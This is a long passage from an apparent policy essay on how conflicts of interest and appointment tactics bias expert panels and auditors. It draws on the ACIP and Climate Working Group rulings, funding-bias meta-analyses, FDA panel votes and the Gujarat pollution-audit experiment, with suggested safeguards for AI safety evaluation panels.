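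In the US, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 puts some limits on that choice. It applies to most groups of outsiders who advise the executive branch. These groups need a charter, and they must generally announce their meetings, hold them in public and make their papers available. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026) also quotes the requirement most relevant to choosing members, which is that a committee must be "fairly balanced" in its viewpoints and in its fitness for its work. Appointing officials must keep both special interests and themselves from unduly influencing the committee.

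The test has two parts because a committee could include every point of view and still be unable to do its work, or consist of excellent specialists who all think alike. The federal appeals court in Boston has held that the test lets officials strike many different balances, so a judge asks only whether the balance is fair given the committee's task. A promoter could exploit the word "balanced" by demanding seats for people who reject well-established findings, and an official can describe nearly any replacement of members as a correction of past bias.

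In 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, chose five researchers for his Climate Working Group, all known for questioning mainstream assessments of climate change. They worked without public meetings. The Energy Department published their report in July, on the same day that the EPA cited it in a proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Two environmental organisations sued. The department dissolved the group in September and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. It also claimed an exemption for groups that only exchange facts with officials, which was difficult to argue because the group had written a long report.

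On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the department had broken the act's requirements on openness and balance. The secrecy made this a fairly easy case, because a judge can establish whether a group announced its meetings without assessing anyone's expertise. But the report had been public for six months by then, so the ruling came too late to prevent it from influencing the EPA's repeal, which was completed in February. The five authors may have had little effect on the repeal, because the EPA rested its decision on its reading of the law.

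### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the CDC on vaccine use since 1964. Most private insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no charge to patients, so its votes have some binding force even though its role is formally advisory.

On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. He cited their financial ties to drug companies, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, from tdefender, the newsletter of a group that opposes the CDC's vaccine schedule. He named the first replacements two days later and others in September and January. He also removed medical associations from the working groups that review evidence for the committee, saying they were special interest groups. The new members withdrew support for flu vaccines containing the preservative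 thimerosal. They also voted to make COVID-19 vaccination an individual decision and, by 8 to 3, to do the same for hepatitis B vaccination of babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, arguing that most of the new members lacked the necessary expertise and shared what the groups called Kennedy's anti-vaccine views. In *Defendants' Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the government maintained that the committee was fairly balanced, pointing out that every member had an advanced degree and that their experience covered a wide range of clinical work and research. At a hearing, its lawyer said that both sides believed in vaccines.

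Judge Brian Murphy sided with the medical groups on 16 March 2026 in a preliminary ruling, finding that they were likely to win but not finally deciding the case. He noted that the committee's function is to advise on the use of vaccines, and that its charter requires members to know about immunisation practice, the clinical use of vaccines, vaccine research or the assessment of vaccine safety. He then checked the roster against those requirements.

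Two of the fifteen members had joined after the medical groups filed their motion, so Murphy assumed they were qualified. Of the other thirteen, he found that six had no apparent expertise in vaccines, among them a psychiatrist, an emergency physician and a transplant surgeon. Three more had some relevant experience but too little. One was an operations researcher with two papers on vaccines, both published within months of his appointment. Another was Robert Malone, whose early work on mRNA technology dated from the 1980s and 1990s. That left four of the thirteen with enough expertise. Murphy accepted that the other nine might be excellent in their own fields. But he concluded that a committee of non-experts does not represent the points of view within the relevant expert community, however much its members disagree with one another.

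Under this reading, an official can't satisfy the balance test by adding outsiders who hold an unusual opinion. But if the experts in a field share a mistaken assumption, as researchers studying lead did under Kehoe, a rule that admits only recognised experts will tend to preserve the mistake. Patterson was a geochemist with no medical training. He had measured lead for years before he challenged the toxicologists, though, so a sensible test of his expertise would have been based on that work and not on his job title.

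Murphy also relied on how Kennedy had made the appointments. The agency had usually taken about two years to choose members. It invited nominations widely, collected references and conflict-of-interest forms, and had a steering committee review the candidates. Kennedy named the first replacements less than four months after taking office. His department published no notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and ignored its own application process. Murphy treated these omissions as evidence that the department had paid little attention to balance, and he found the appointments arbitrary because the government had not explained them.

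Those procedures are less secure than they sound. In December 2025, during the lawsuit, the government removed the regulatory requirement that such committees have a membership balance plan. The vaccine committee still had one, which Murphy used, but when a panel's safeguards exist only in regulations, the officials they restrain can remove them.

Murphy did not rule on whether Kennedy had exerted undue influence, so the decision does not establish that anyone manufactured a consensus. The evidence on qualifications was also one-sided, because the government had submitted little beyond the short biographies on the committee's website. Murphy acknowledged that fuller records might show more relevant experience. Siri, a lawyer who opposes the ruling and thinks the old committee neglected safety, finds the thin filing suspicious. He argues in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the government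 could easily have filed the members' full records if it had wanted to win.

### What the remedy cost

After finding the panel unlawful, Judge Murphy had to choose a remedy. The medical groups wanted him to forbid the committee to meet. The government said he should suspend only as many members as balance required, but Murphy rejected that option because choosing whom to suspend would have meant picking the committee himself. He suspended all 13 appointments, including those of the four members whose expertise he had not faulted, because he thought the selection process had tainted the whole group. He did not reinstate the 17 members Kennedy had dismissed, so the committee was left with two members, too few to hold a meeting.

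He also suspended every vote the new committee had taken, although the medical groups had challenged only three. UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which summarises a *Guardian* report, mentions one affected recommendation, on new products against respiratory syncytial virus. Insurers appeared to be covering the products anyway.

Recommendations from before June 2025 remain in force, so most people can still get their usual vaccines without charge, but those recommendations don't cover new vaccines. In August 2026, the Food and Drug Administration approved a Moderna mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* explains that private insurers do not have to pay for it without a recommendation, and that pharmacists in some states may not give it. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out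 of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who paid $40. A recommendation in December 2026 could require insurers to pay from January 2028, but one in January 2027 might not do so until January 2029.

An empty committee therefore holds back new vaccines without affecting old ones. That result is acceptable to anyone who wants new vaccines refused, and they can get it without winning a vote. Opponents of an AI system's release could use the same tactic against a panel if the rules forbid release without its verdict.

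People disagree about who is responsible for the vacancy. Experts interviewed by the *Guardian* said nothing prevented Kennedy from appointing new members by the proper procedure. Siri agrees, and adds that the government never asked for Murphy's order to be put on hold during the appeal. The government's lawyer, Matthew Zorn, told the appeals court that any new committee would be "right back in court". Both accounts could be partly true, since an official who feared another lawsuit could have reduced the risk by following the published process.

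### The appeal

The government appealed the suspension of the thirteen members in late April. It did not appeal Murphy's suspension of the committee's votes or of a January 2026 decision, made without consulting the committee, to cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from seventeen to eleven. Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, complained that a single district judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system".

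The government's main arguments were about whether the court could hear the case, and had little to do with vaccines or expertise. In *Defendants' Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026), the government raised the possibility that the medical groups lacked standing, the right to sue that comes from having suffered an injury of one's own. It also questioned whether appointing a committee member is a final agency action, the only kind a court can normally review under the law the groups had used. Murphy had accepted that the groups were injured, partly because they had taken part in the committee's working groups until Kennedy removed them.

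Three appeal judges heard the case on 6 October 2026, and some of them had doubts about the order. The chief judge, David Barron, said it was hard to know "precisely what harm this relief was designed to address", the Cyprus Mail reported. *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, by Malone and Malone, gives a fuller account. Robert Malone, one of the thirteen suspended members, has an obvious interest in the outcome, but he quotes from the transcript, and the remarks fit the news reports. The statute Murphy had relied on lets a court "postpone the effective date" of an action. Barron pointed out that the appointments had already taken effect, so there was nothing to postpone. The medical groups' lawyer, Andrew Pincus, conceded that the statute was "a little hard" to apply and suggested other sources of authority.

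Judge William Kayatta asked Pincus whether his clients would still have been injured if the suspended members met the next day and adopted exactly the recommendation the clients wanted. Pincus said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced. Judge Joshua Dunlap asked whether Murphy had judged the balance of the whole committee or only graded its members one by one.

Kayatta's question points to a weakness in any attempt to protect a panel's membership through the courts. A packed panel may harm people who cannot yet show an injury, such as patients who will one day miss a vaccine or, in the case of AI, everyone who would be exposed to a system that the panel wrongly cleared. If only people with a present injury can sue, nobody may be able to challenge the panel until it has made its decision.

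The court had still not ruled in the second half of November 2026. By then, Jaxen counted three cancelled meetings in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* and wrote that the next was scheduled for 24 to 26 February 2027. The CDC had published a call for nominations on 30 October, so a properly appointed committee may take over before the judges decide what was wrong with the last one. A government victory would lift the thirteen members' suspension, but their earlier votes would stay suspended.

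### How a conflict charge can empty a panel

Kennedy justified the dismissals as a defence of the committee's independence, and the worry had some basis. In 2009 the health department's inspector general found omissions in nearly all the financial disclosure forms filed by advisers across the CDC's committees. The agency had failed to identify or resolve a potential conflict for 64 percent of those advisers. But the forms dated from 2007. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of vaccine committee members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024, which is about one member of a committee of 17. Members can leave ties off their forms, so the true figure may be higher, but it would have to be far higher to justify dismissing everyone.

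The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal. A member with a tie to a vaccine maker misses only the votes that could affect that company, and the rest of the committee carries on. This protects the panel because each recusal depends on a particular tie and a particular vote. Dismissing the whole committee on a general charge of conflicts requires no finding about any individual and leaves every seat vacant. If the person who makes the charge also fills the seats, he can replace a majority in a few days without disputing the experts' conclusions.

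Others have since made the same charge against the medical groups. A lawyer for Children's Health Defense, which campaigns against the CDC's vaccine schedule, called the American Academy of Pediatrics "deeply conflicted" in *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*, from tdefender. The academy does receive money from Pfizer, Moderna, Merck and Sanofi. This funding is a good reason to read its vaccine advice with care, but it doesn't affect whether the thirteen appointees met the committee charter's requirements.

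A conflict-of-interest rule can also tilt a panel without dismissing everyone, if it covers only certain kinds of money. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred anyone who held one of the agency's research grants from serving on its advisory committees, so grant holders had to give up either their grants or their seats. He said that members of three committees had received $77 million in such grants in three years. A scientist who depends on an agency for funding might well hesitate to criticise it. But the EPA is a major funder of pollution research, so the rule excluded many of the academics who knew most about the subject, and Pruitt imposed no similar ban on people who worked for the companies the agency regulates.

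Federal courts found fault with the policy in 2020, largely because the EPA had not adequately explained why it had abandoned its earlier view that such grants were compatible with service. The agency then dropped the policy. One of the lawsuits produced the appeals court decision about balance that Murphy applied six years later. In March 2021 Michael Regan, Pruitt's successor under President Biden, dismissed more than forty members of two EPA science boards before their terms expired, saying he was restoring the boards' integrity. This showed that a new administration could clear a scientific board for the sake of its independence, four years before Kennedy did so.

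A panel could still guard against real conflicts of interest and be harder to pack if it applied one rule to all sources of money, had someone other than the appointing official decide each case, and let members stay until qualified successors were ready. For AI, people would still dispute which money to count. A blocker would gain from excluding everyone paid by a developer, and a promoter would gain from excluding everyone funded by charities concerned about AI risk. Either could present the ban as an ethics reform.

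## How far funding shifts published findings and panel votes

Rules that exclude people with financial ties are based on the assumption that such ties change what experts conclude. Researchers have mostly tested this by collecting papers on one question, sorting them by who paid the authors, and counting how many in each group reached the conclusion the payer would have wanted. Some have done the same with panel members' votes. Industry ties are associated with very large differences in the conclusions of review articles and moderate differences in the results of drug trials. They are also associated with differences in votes, but these have seldom changed a panel's decision.

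### Reviews of the same evidence

The largest difference comes from tobacco research. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. Review articles summarise existing studies, so their authors could all draw on much the same evidence. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 percent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 percent). After adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero found that only the industry tie predicted the conclusion.

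The BMJ news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with industry ties were 88 times more likely to find no harm. This confuses the odds ratio that Barnes and Bero had reported with a risk ratio. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2, or 14.5, for tied authors and 10 to 65, or 0.15, for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives about 94, which the adjustments lowered to 88. But 94% of reviews by tied authors found no harm, compared with 13% of reviews by the others, so the risk ratio is only about 7. That is still a huge difference, about 80 percentage points. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

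Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, found a similar pattern for sugary drinks and weight gain. They collected 17 systematic reviews, which search the literature by stated rules, and counted 18 conclusions because one review reached different answers for adults and children. Two researchers classified each conclusion without knowing the authors' funding. Five of the six conclusions from reviews with declared food industry ties reported no clear link, compared with two of the twelve from reviews without such ties. The risk ratio is 5, but with so few reviews the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 19.

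The exception among the six tied reviews had a tie to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which may not have shared the soft drink makers' interests. The other five all reached conclusions that suited those makers. Most of the tied reviewers claimed only that the evidence was inconclusive, not that the drinks were harmless, but that is enough for companies whose product is already on sale.

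Makers of artificially sweetened drinks would prefer reviews to find that their products help with weight. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020), in *Correction*, give corrected figures showing that 18 of the 22 reviews whose authors had food industry ties reached favourable conclusions on that question, against 1 of the 9 without ties. The table scales all three comparisons to 100 reviews, although the real samples were much smaller for the drinks.

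| Subject of the reviews | Conclusion counted | Per 100 with industry ties | Per 100 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive smoking | Not harmful | 94 | 13 |
| Sugary drinks and weight | No clear link | 83 | 17 |
| Artificially sweetened drinks and weight | Favourable to the drinks | 82 | 11 |

### Trials of drugs and devices

Someone who runs a trial has less freedom than someone who writes a review, because the patients' results limit what the trial can report, so findings differ less with funding in trials than in reviews. The main source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues (2017), published by Cochrane, an international network that pools medical studies. It covers 75 papers that compared sponsored trials with others. Those papers draw on more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical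 Science*.

Sponsored studies were more likely than independently funded ones to find that the sponsor's product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27. If 50 of every 100 independently funded trials favoured a product, that ratio would imply about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials, or 14 more, with a margin of error from about 8 to 18. The ratio for favourable overall conclusions was 1.34, which would mean 67 in 100 from the same baseline.

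Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) quotes Bero, the senior author of this review, calling the review "definitive evidence" of bias. But her team rated the quality of the evidence as only moderate on whether products worked, low on conclusions, and very low on harms. A safety panel would care most about harms, but only four papers had compared them. The resulting ratio of 1.37 could plausibly be as low as 0.64 or as high as 2.93, a range too wide to show the direction of any bias.

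The pattern is also less consistent outside drugs and devices. FoodNavigator-Asia's *Review of industry-sponsored nutrition studies* (2016) describes a pooled analysis of 340 nutrition studies that found a ratio of 1.31, about the same as for drugs, but with a margin of error that just includes no difference. In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists eleven studies of the question, five of which found an association. Most of the eleven used samples chosen fairly arbitrarily.

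When nearly every trial is favourable, funding can't raise the share much further. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of those with only industry money and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. That is a difference of 12 trials in 100, though the odds ratio of 2.9 makes it look larger. Because all of these trials had some industry money, the comparison can't show what fully independent researchers would have found.

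### Where the difference arises

Sloppy methods don't seem to explain why funding shifts findings. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well sponsored and independent trials assigned patients to treatments or followed them up. Sponsored trials were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. A panel that checked each trial against a standard list of flaws would therefore miss the problem.

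A sponsor can influence a trial's result before the trial begins, by choosing the question. It can compare its drug with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it works better than a rival drug, or use the rival at too low a dose. It can also choose an endpoint, the outcome a trial measures, on which its product is likely to look good. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examines 192 trials that compared a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with another drug. All but three measured only surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol levels, which stand in for outcomes patients care about, such as heart attacks. Researchers can have good reasons to use surrogates, which make trials faster and cheaper, but a drug that lowers cholesterol more does not necessarily save more lives. Of the 95 trials that declared industry funding, only 20 disclosed the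 sponsor's role, and in 19 of those the sponsor had taken some part in the study.

Researchers have further choices to make when they analyze their data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the statistical standards in several studies conducted by, or in collaboration with, researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook. One study of benefits to well-being accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large less than one time in ten. Studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election used stricter corrections for having tested many outcomes at once. One found 2.6 percent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left Facebook. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it, so the researchers reported no significant effect. Either figure would have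 met the standard used for well-being. The strict correction was good practice, but using a lenient standard for benefits and a strict one for harms distorts the record.

Some results are never published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook study reporting that a measure against hate speech had failed, though the company has presumably tried some that did. Comparisons of published trials leave out unpublished ones, so they may understate the effect of funding.

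Authors can also write a conclusion that their own results don't support. Lundh and colleagues found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones, with a ratio of 0.83. If they agreed in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. A panel can guard against this with fairly little effort by reading the results and drawing its own conclusions.

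### Whether the money is the cause

None of these researchers assigned funding at random, so something else could explain the differences. A company might fund researchers who already agree with it, which is called industrial selection. Three of the four company-funded reviews of sugary drinks stated that the company had no part in choosing or interpreting the studies, and this may well be true. But a panel reading them would face the same one-sided literature whether the company had changed the authors' views or funded them because they already agreed. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because a rule against interference by sponsors would do nothing about selection, whereas letting someone else choose the researchers would address both.

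There is some evidence that benefits from a company also change people's behavior. The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) describes a study of doctors who attended two all-expenses-paid symposia on new drugs. Eighty-five percent of those interviewed said accepting such invitations would not influence them, but their prescriptions for the drugs nearly tripled afterwards, far more than the national increase. The researchers compared the same doctors before and after, so a fixed prior opinion can't explain the change. The doctors may still have learned something useful at the symposia, or the company may have invited those already about to try the drugs.

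Sponsored trials might also report better results because companies test better products. A company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug it expects to fail. The best check on this explanation is to compare trials of the same treatment for the same condition. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects* does this by combining eight earlier analyses covering 2,725 trials. Overall, commercial funding made no statistically significant difference to the estimated benefit. But trials at high risk of influence by the funder exaggerated the benefit by 12 percent on average, with a margin of error from 3 to 21 percent. The researchers ask for confirmation because their overall result conflicts with earlier work.

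This objection seriously challenges the simple claim that industry money biases trials. At least part of Cochrane's 27 percent probably comes from which products and comparisons companies choose to test. The objection is weaker for reviews, whose authors were judging the same products from overlapping evidence. It also can't explain why sponsored authors' conclusions don't match their own results.

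A difference between two groups' findings also doesn't show which group is wrong. Researchers without industry money have careers to advance and may publish alarming results more readily than dull ones. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues reply that a food company wants sales, while a researcher wants the truth at best and a career at worst, which is too kind to researchers. They are more convincing when they point to later and larger studies, including the two best trials in children, which support a link between sugary drinks and weight. It is now clear that passive smoking is harmful, and nearly all the authors with tobacco ties were wrong about it. For most drug comparisons, there is no independent answer to check the findings against.

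### Votes on drug panels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on some drugs before it decides whether to approve them. It doesn't have to follow their votes but usually does. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* reports that when they disagreed between 2010 and 2021, it was usually the agency that favoured approval. The FDA published members' votes and at least some of their financial ties, so researchers could compare the two.

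The largest study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. According to the New York Times, members overall had a 52 percent chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review. The chance was 63 percent for members with a financial interest in that company alone, a difference of about 11 votes in 100, and 84 percent for members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone.

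Members with ties to both the company and its competitors were not significantly more likely to favour it than members with no ties. A plausible reason is that a consultant to five companies depends less on each one, and a vote for one may hurt another. But the estimate for these members was still slightly in the company's favour, with an odds ratio of 1.16, compared with 1.49 for members with ties only to the company. Pham-Kanter's data therefore don't show that having several clients makes an expert neutral. They do suggest that exclusive ties deserve the strictest rules, especially a seat on a company's own advisory board.

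An earlier study points the other way. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004, of which 76 had a usable vote on a specific drug. Members with ties to a competitor were 20 percent more likely to vote for the drug under review, while those with ties to its maker showed no clear difference. Lurie and colleagues suggested that any industry tie might indicate a friendly attitude to drug companies, but they could test ties to the maker in only 11 meetings. Pham-Kanter's study is the better guide because its sample is much larger.

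Lurie and colleagues also asked whether removing members with conflicts would have changed the results. It would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 of the 43 meetings where such members voted, and more favourable at 8. The 31 overstates the bias, since removing anyone from a panel that unanimously favours a drug shrinks the margin. Removing members with conflicts would not have turned a favourable vote into an unfavourable one, or the reverse, at any meeting.

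In Pham-Kanter's data, about 13 percent of participants had an interest in a company under review, which is fewer than two people on a panel of 13. If each was 11 percentage points more likely to favour the company, together they would add about a fifth of a vote on average, enough to change the outcome only when the vote was very close.

But members with financial ties can change the outcome when a panel has many of them and is divided. In February 2005, a committee considered the heart risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 percent for members without conflicts. Without the members with ties, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. This meeting was outside Lurie's sample and became well known because its result was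 so striking, so it isn't evidence of how often ties change a panel's recommendation.

James Cooper and Joseph Golec of George Mason University argue that conflicts of interest on FDA advisory panels rarely affect outcomes. They used share prices as a benchmark, reasoning that investors see nearly the same evidence as the panel. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports that panels with conflicts made up most of the sample but produced only 42 percent of the approvals that surprised the market. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because investors who know that a panel leans toward approval will expect approval, so a biased vote would not surprise them. Cooper and Golec also found that the FDA's overall approval rates were close to the panels', but the agency may have been following the panels' advice.

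All these studies also miss influence that doesn't come through a voter's own finances. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 times that a drug's sponsor had flown in a speaker for the public part of a meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations*, note that the FDA has given less attention to patient and consumer representatives whose organisations receive drug company money. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* treats intellectual bias, a member's strong prior conviction, as a separate problem from money.

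### The case for keeping industry's experts

The Searle Civil Justice Institute, which set up a task force on FDA advisory committees, warns that strict conflict-of-interest rules could make the agency's decisions worse by depriving panels of expertise. The 2005 panel that considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Pham-Kanter also objects to simply counting financial ties, telling Relias Media that "we will lose some good along with the bad".

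The shortage may be less severe than this suggests. In 7 of the 16 committees in Lurie's sample, no more than 20 percent of attendances involved a conflict. A panel can also hear an expert without giving her a vote, and the FDA has sometimes let members with conflicts attend on those terms. The muraglitazar panel could have questioned its cardiologist about the heart data and then voted without him. But a nonvoting expert may still persuade the voting members, so they would need to know about the conflict before the discussion.

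### What the same comparison would need for AI

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous or behaves in ways its makers did not intend. To measure whether funding changes the findings, researchers would need several teams with different funders to evaluate the same model on the same question, with equal access to the model. If the developer's team could examine the whole model and outsiders could only send it questions, a difference in their findings might come from their access rather than their funding. Such a study would be hard to arrange while developers hold most of the evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology companies' scientists generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish.

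Evaluators would have to disclose who paid them, who chose the tests and who could stop publication. Free computing time and early access to models should count as payment. Money from organisations that campaign about AI risk should also count, because otherwise the study could detect promoters' influence but not blockers'. A public register would have to list each evaluation before it began, including trial runs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that companies can try several designs in private and then publicly commit to the one that worked.

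People who did not know who funded each evaluation would then classify its findings, as in the sugary drinks study, and record the results separately from the authors' conclusions. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 64 favourable findings in 100, the size of Cochrane's effect, a study needs roughly 200 evaluations in each group. An effect as large as the one for passive smoking would show up in a few dozen. Repeated tests of a few similar models would provide less information than the same number of tests on more varied models.

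Researchers could partly avoid the problem of not knowing the true answer by building some models with a hidden flaw and others without one. They would then know which verdicts were correct and could count false clearances and false refusals. If they also randomly assigned evaluators to a payer who wanted clearance, one who wanted refusal or a neutral one, prior opinions could not explain a consistent difference between the groups. The flaws would have to resemble those of real systems, and evaluators might behave better if they knew researchers were studying them.

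At a minimum, each panel member's votes and financial ties should be public, including company names and amounts. Lurie and colleagues had to work from meeting transcripts because the FDA refused to release members' disclosure forms. An AI panel's record should also show whether a member advises one developer or several, since Pham-Kanter's results suggest that this matters more than whether the member has any tie at all.

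## Experiments with auditors paid by those they audit

Companies choose which researchers to fund, so comparing funded with unfunded work can't fully separate the effect of the money from the effect of the choice. A randomised experiment avoids this problem. In 2009 and 2010, four economists and the pollution regulator of Gujarat, in western India, randomly chose which factories could keep hiring their own auditors. The results are the most direct evidence on whether auditors report differently when they depend on the client for their next job.

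### How the factories bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections had failed to control industrial pollution. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit an audit every year. The factories in the experiment belonged to a class that hired and paid private audit firms. An audit team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the factory and the regulator.

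The court had anticipated conflicts of interest and set safeguards, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) list in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

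The low prices of audits suggested that the safeguards were not working. Auditors and factory managers said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. Factories that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the required measurements. The regulator assumed that the reports were unreliable and hardly used them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished because the regulator wasn't following them up.

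### What the experiment changed

The sample was all 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these audits. For 233 of them, chosen at random, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned the auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
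- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

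The other 240 factories carried on as before. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of them, so the researchers could compare honest measurements with audit reports under both systems.

### What the auditors had been reporting

The clearest figures are for particles in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73 percent of factories as between three quarters of the limit and the limit. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, only 19 percent were in that range. The colleges found 59 percent of factories above the limit, compared with 7 percent in the auditors' reports.

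A pile-up of readings just below a limit does not prove cheating, because factories might clean their smoke only as much as the law demands, or a friendly regulator might set the limit where most factories already are. But the colleges would then have found the same pile-up, and they did not. They also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that inventing a reading safely below the limit took less effort than documenting a very low one, so auditors probably invented some of the false readings to save effort.

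Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued. For smoke particles, auditors still placed 39 percent of factories in the band just below the limit, while the colleges found 14 percent there.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firms were less likely to report a factory as compliant when the central fund paid them, so the result is not due to more honest firms volunteering for the new system. The firms' behaviour depended on the terms of each job, which a certification body would miss if it looked only for auditors of good character.

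About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

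The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. This matches how the regulator imposed penalties. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. An AI developer would have similarly little reason to respond to an honest audit if a bad result had no consequences.

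The new system cost about $1,300 more per factory. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at $7,300 but call the figures far from definitive. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if auditors and the people checking them began to collude.

### What the bundle cannot separate

The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and who checked the work, all at once. The sample was too small to test each change separately, so nobody can say how much of the 80 percent came from each.

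Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. Checks alone do little if factories still choose the auditor, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. Assigning auditors at random does not help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. This reasoning about incentives is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

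There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus and the checks each had an effect. When the bonus began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. But the bonus began for all auditors under the new system at the same time, so another change at the start of that year could have caused the jump. Auditors under the old system also seemed to report more accurately after the colleges checked one of their factories, which suggests that fear of a check matters by itself.

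Evidence on the effects of choice and payment has to come from outside Gujarat. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because drivers in areas with many stations may own different cars, but it supports the idea that leniency pays when clients can easily go elsewhere.

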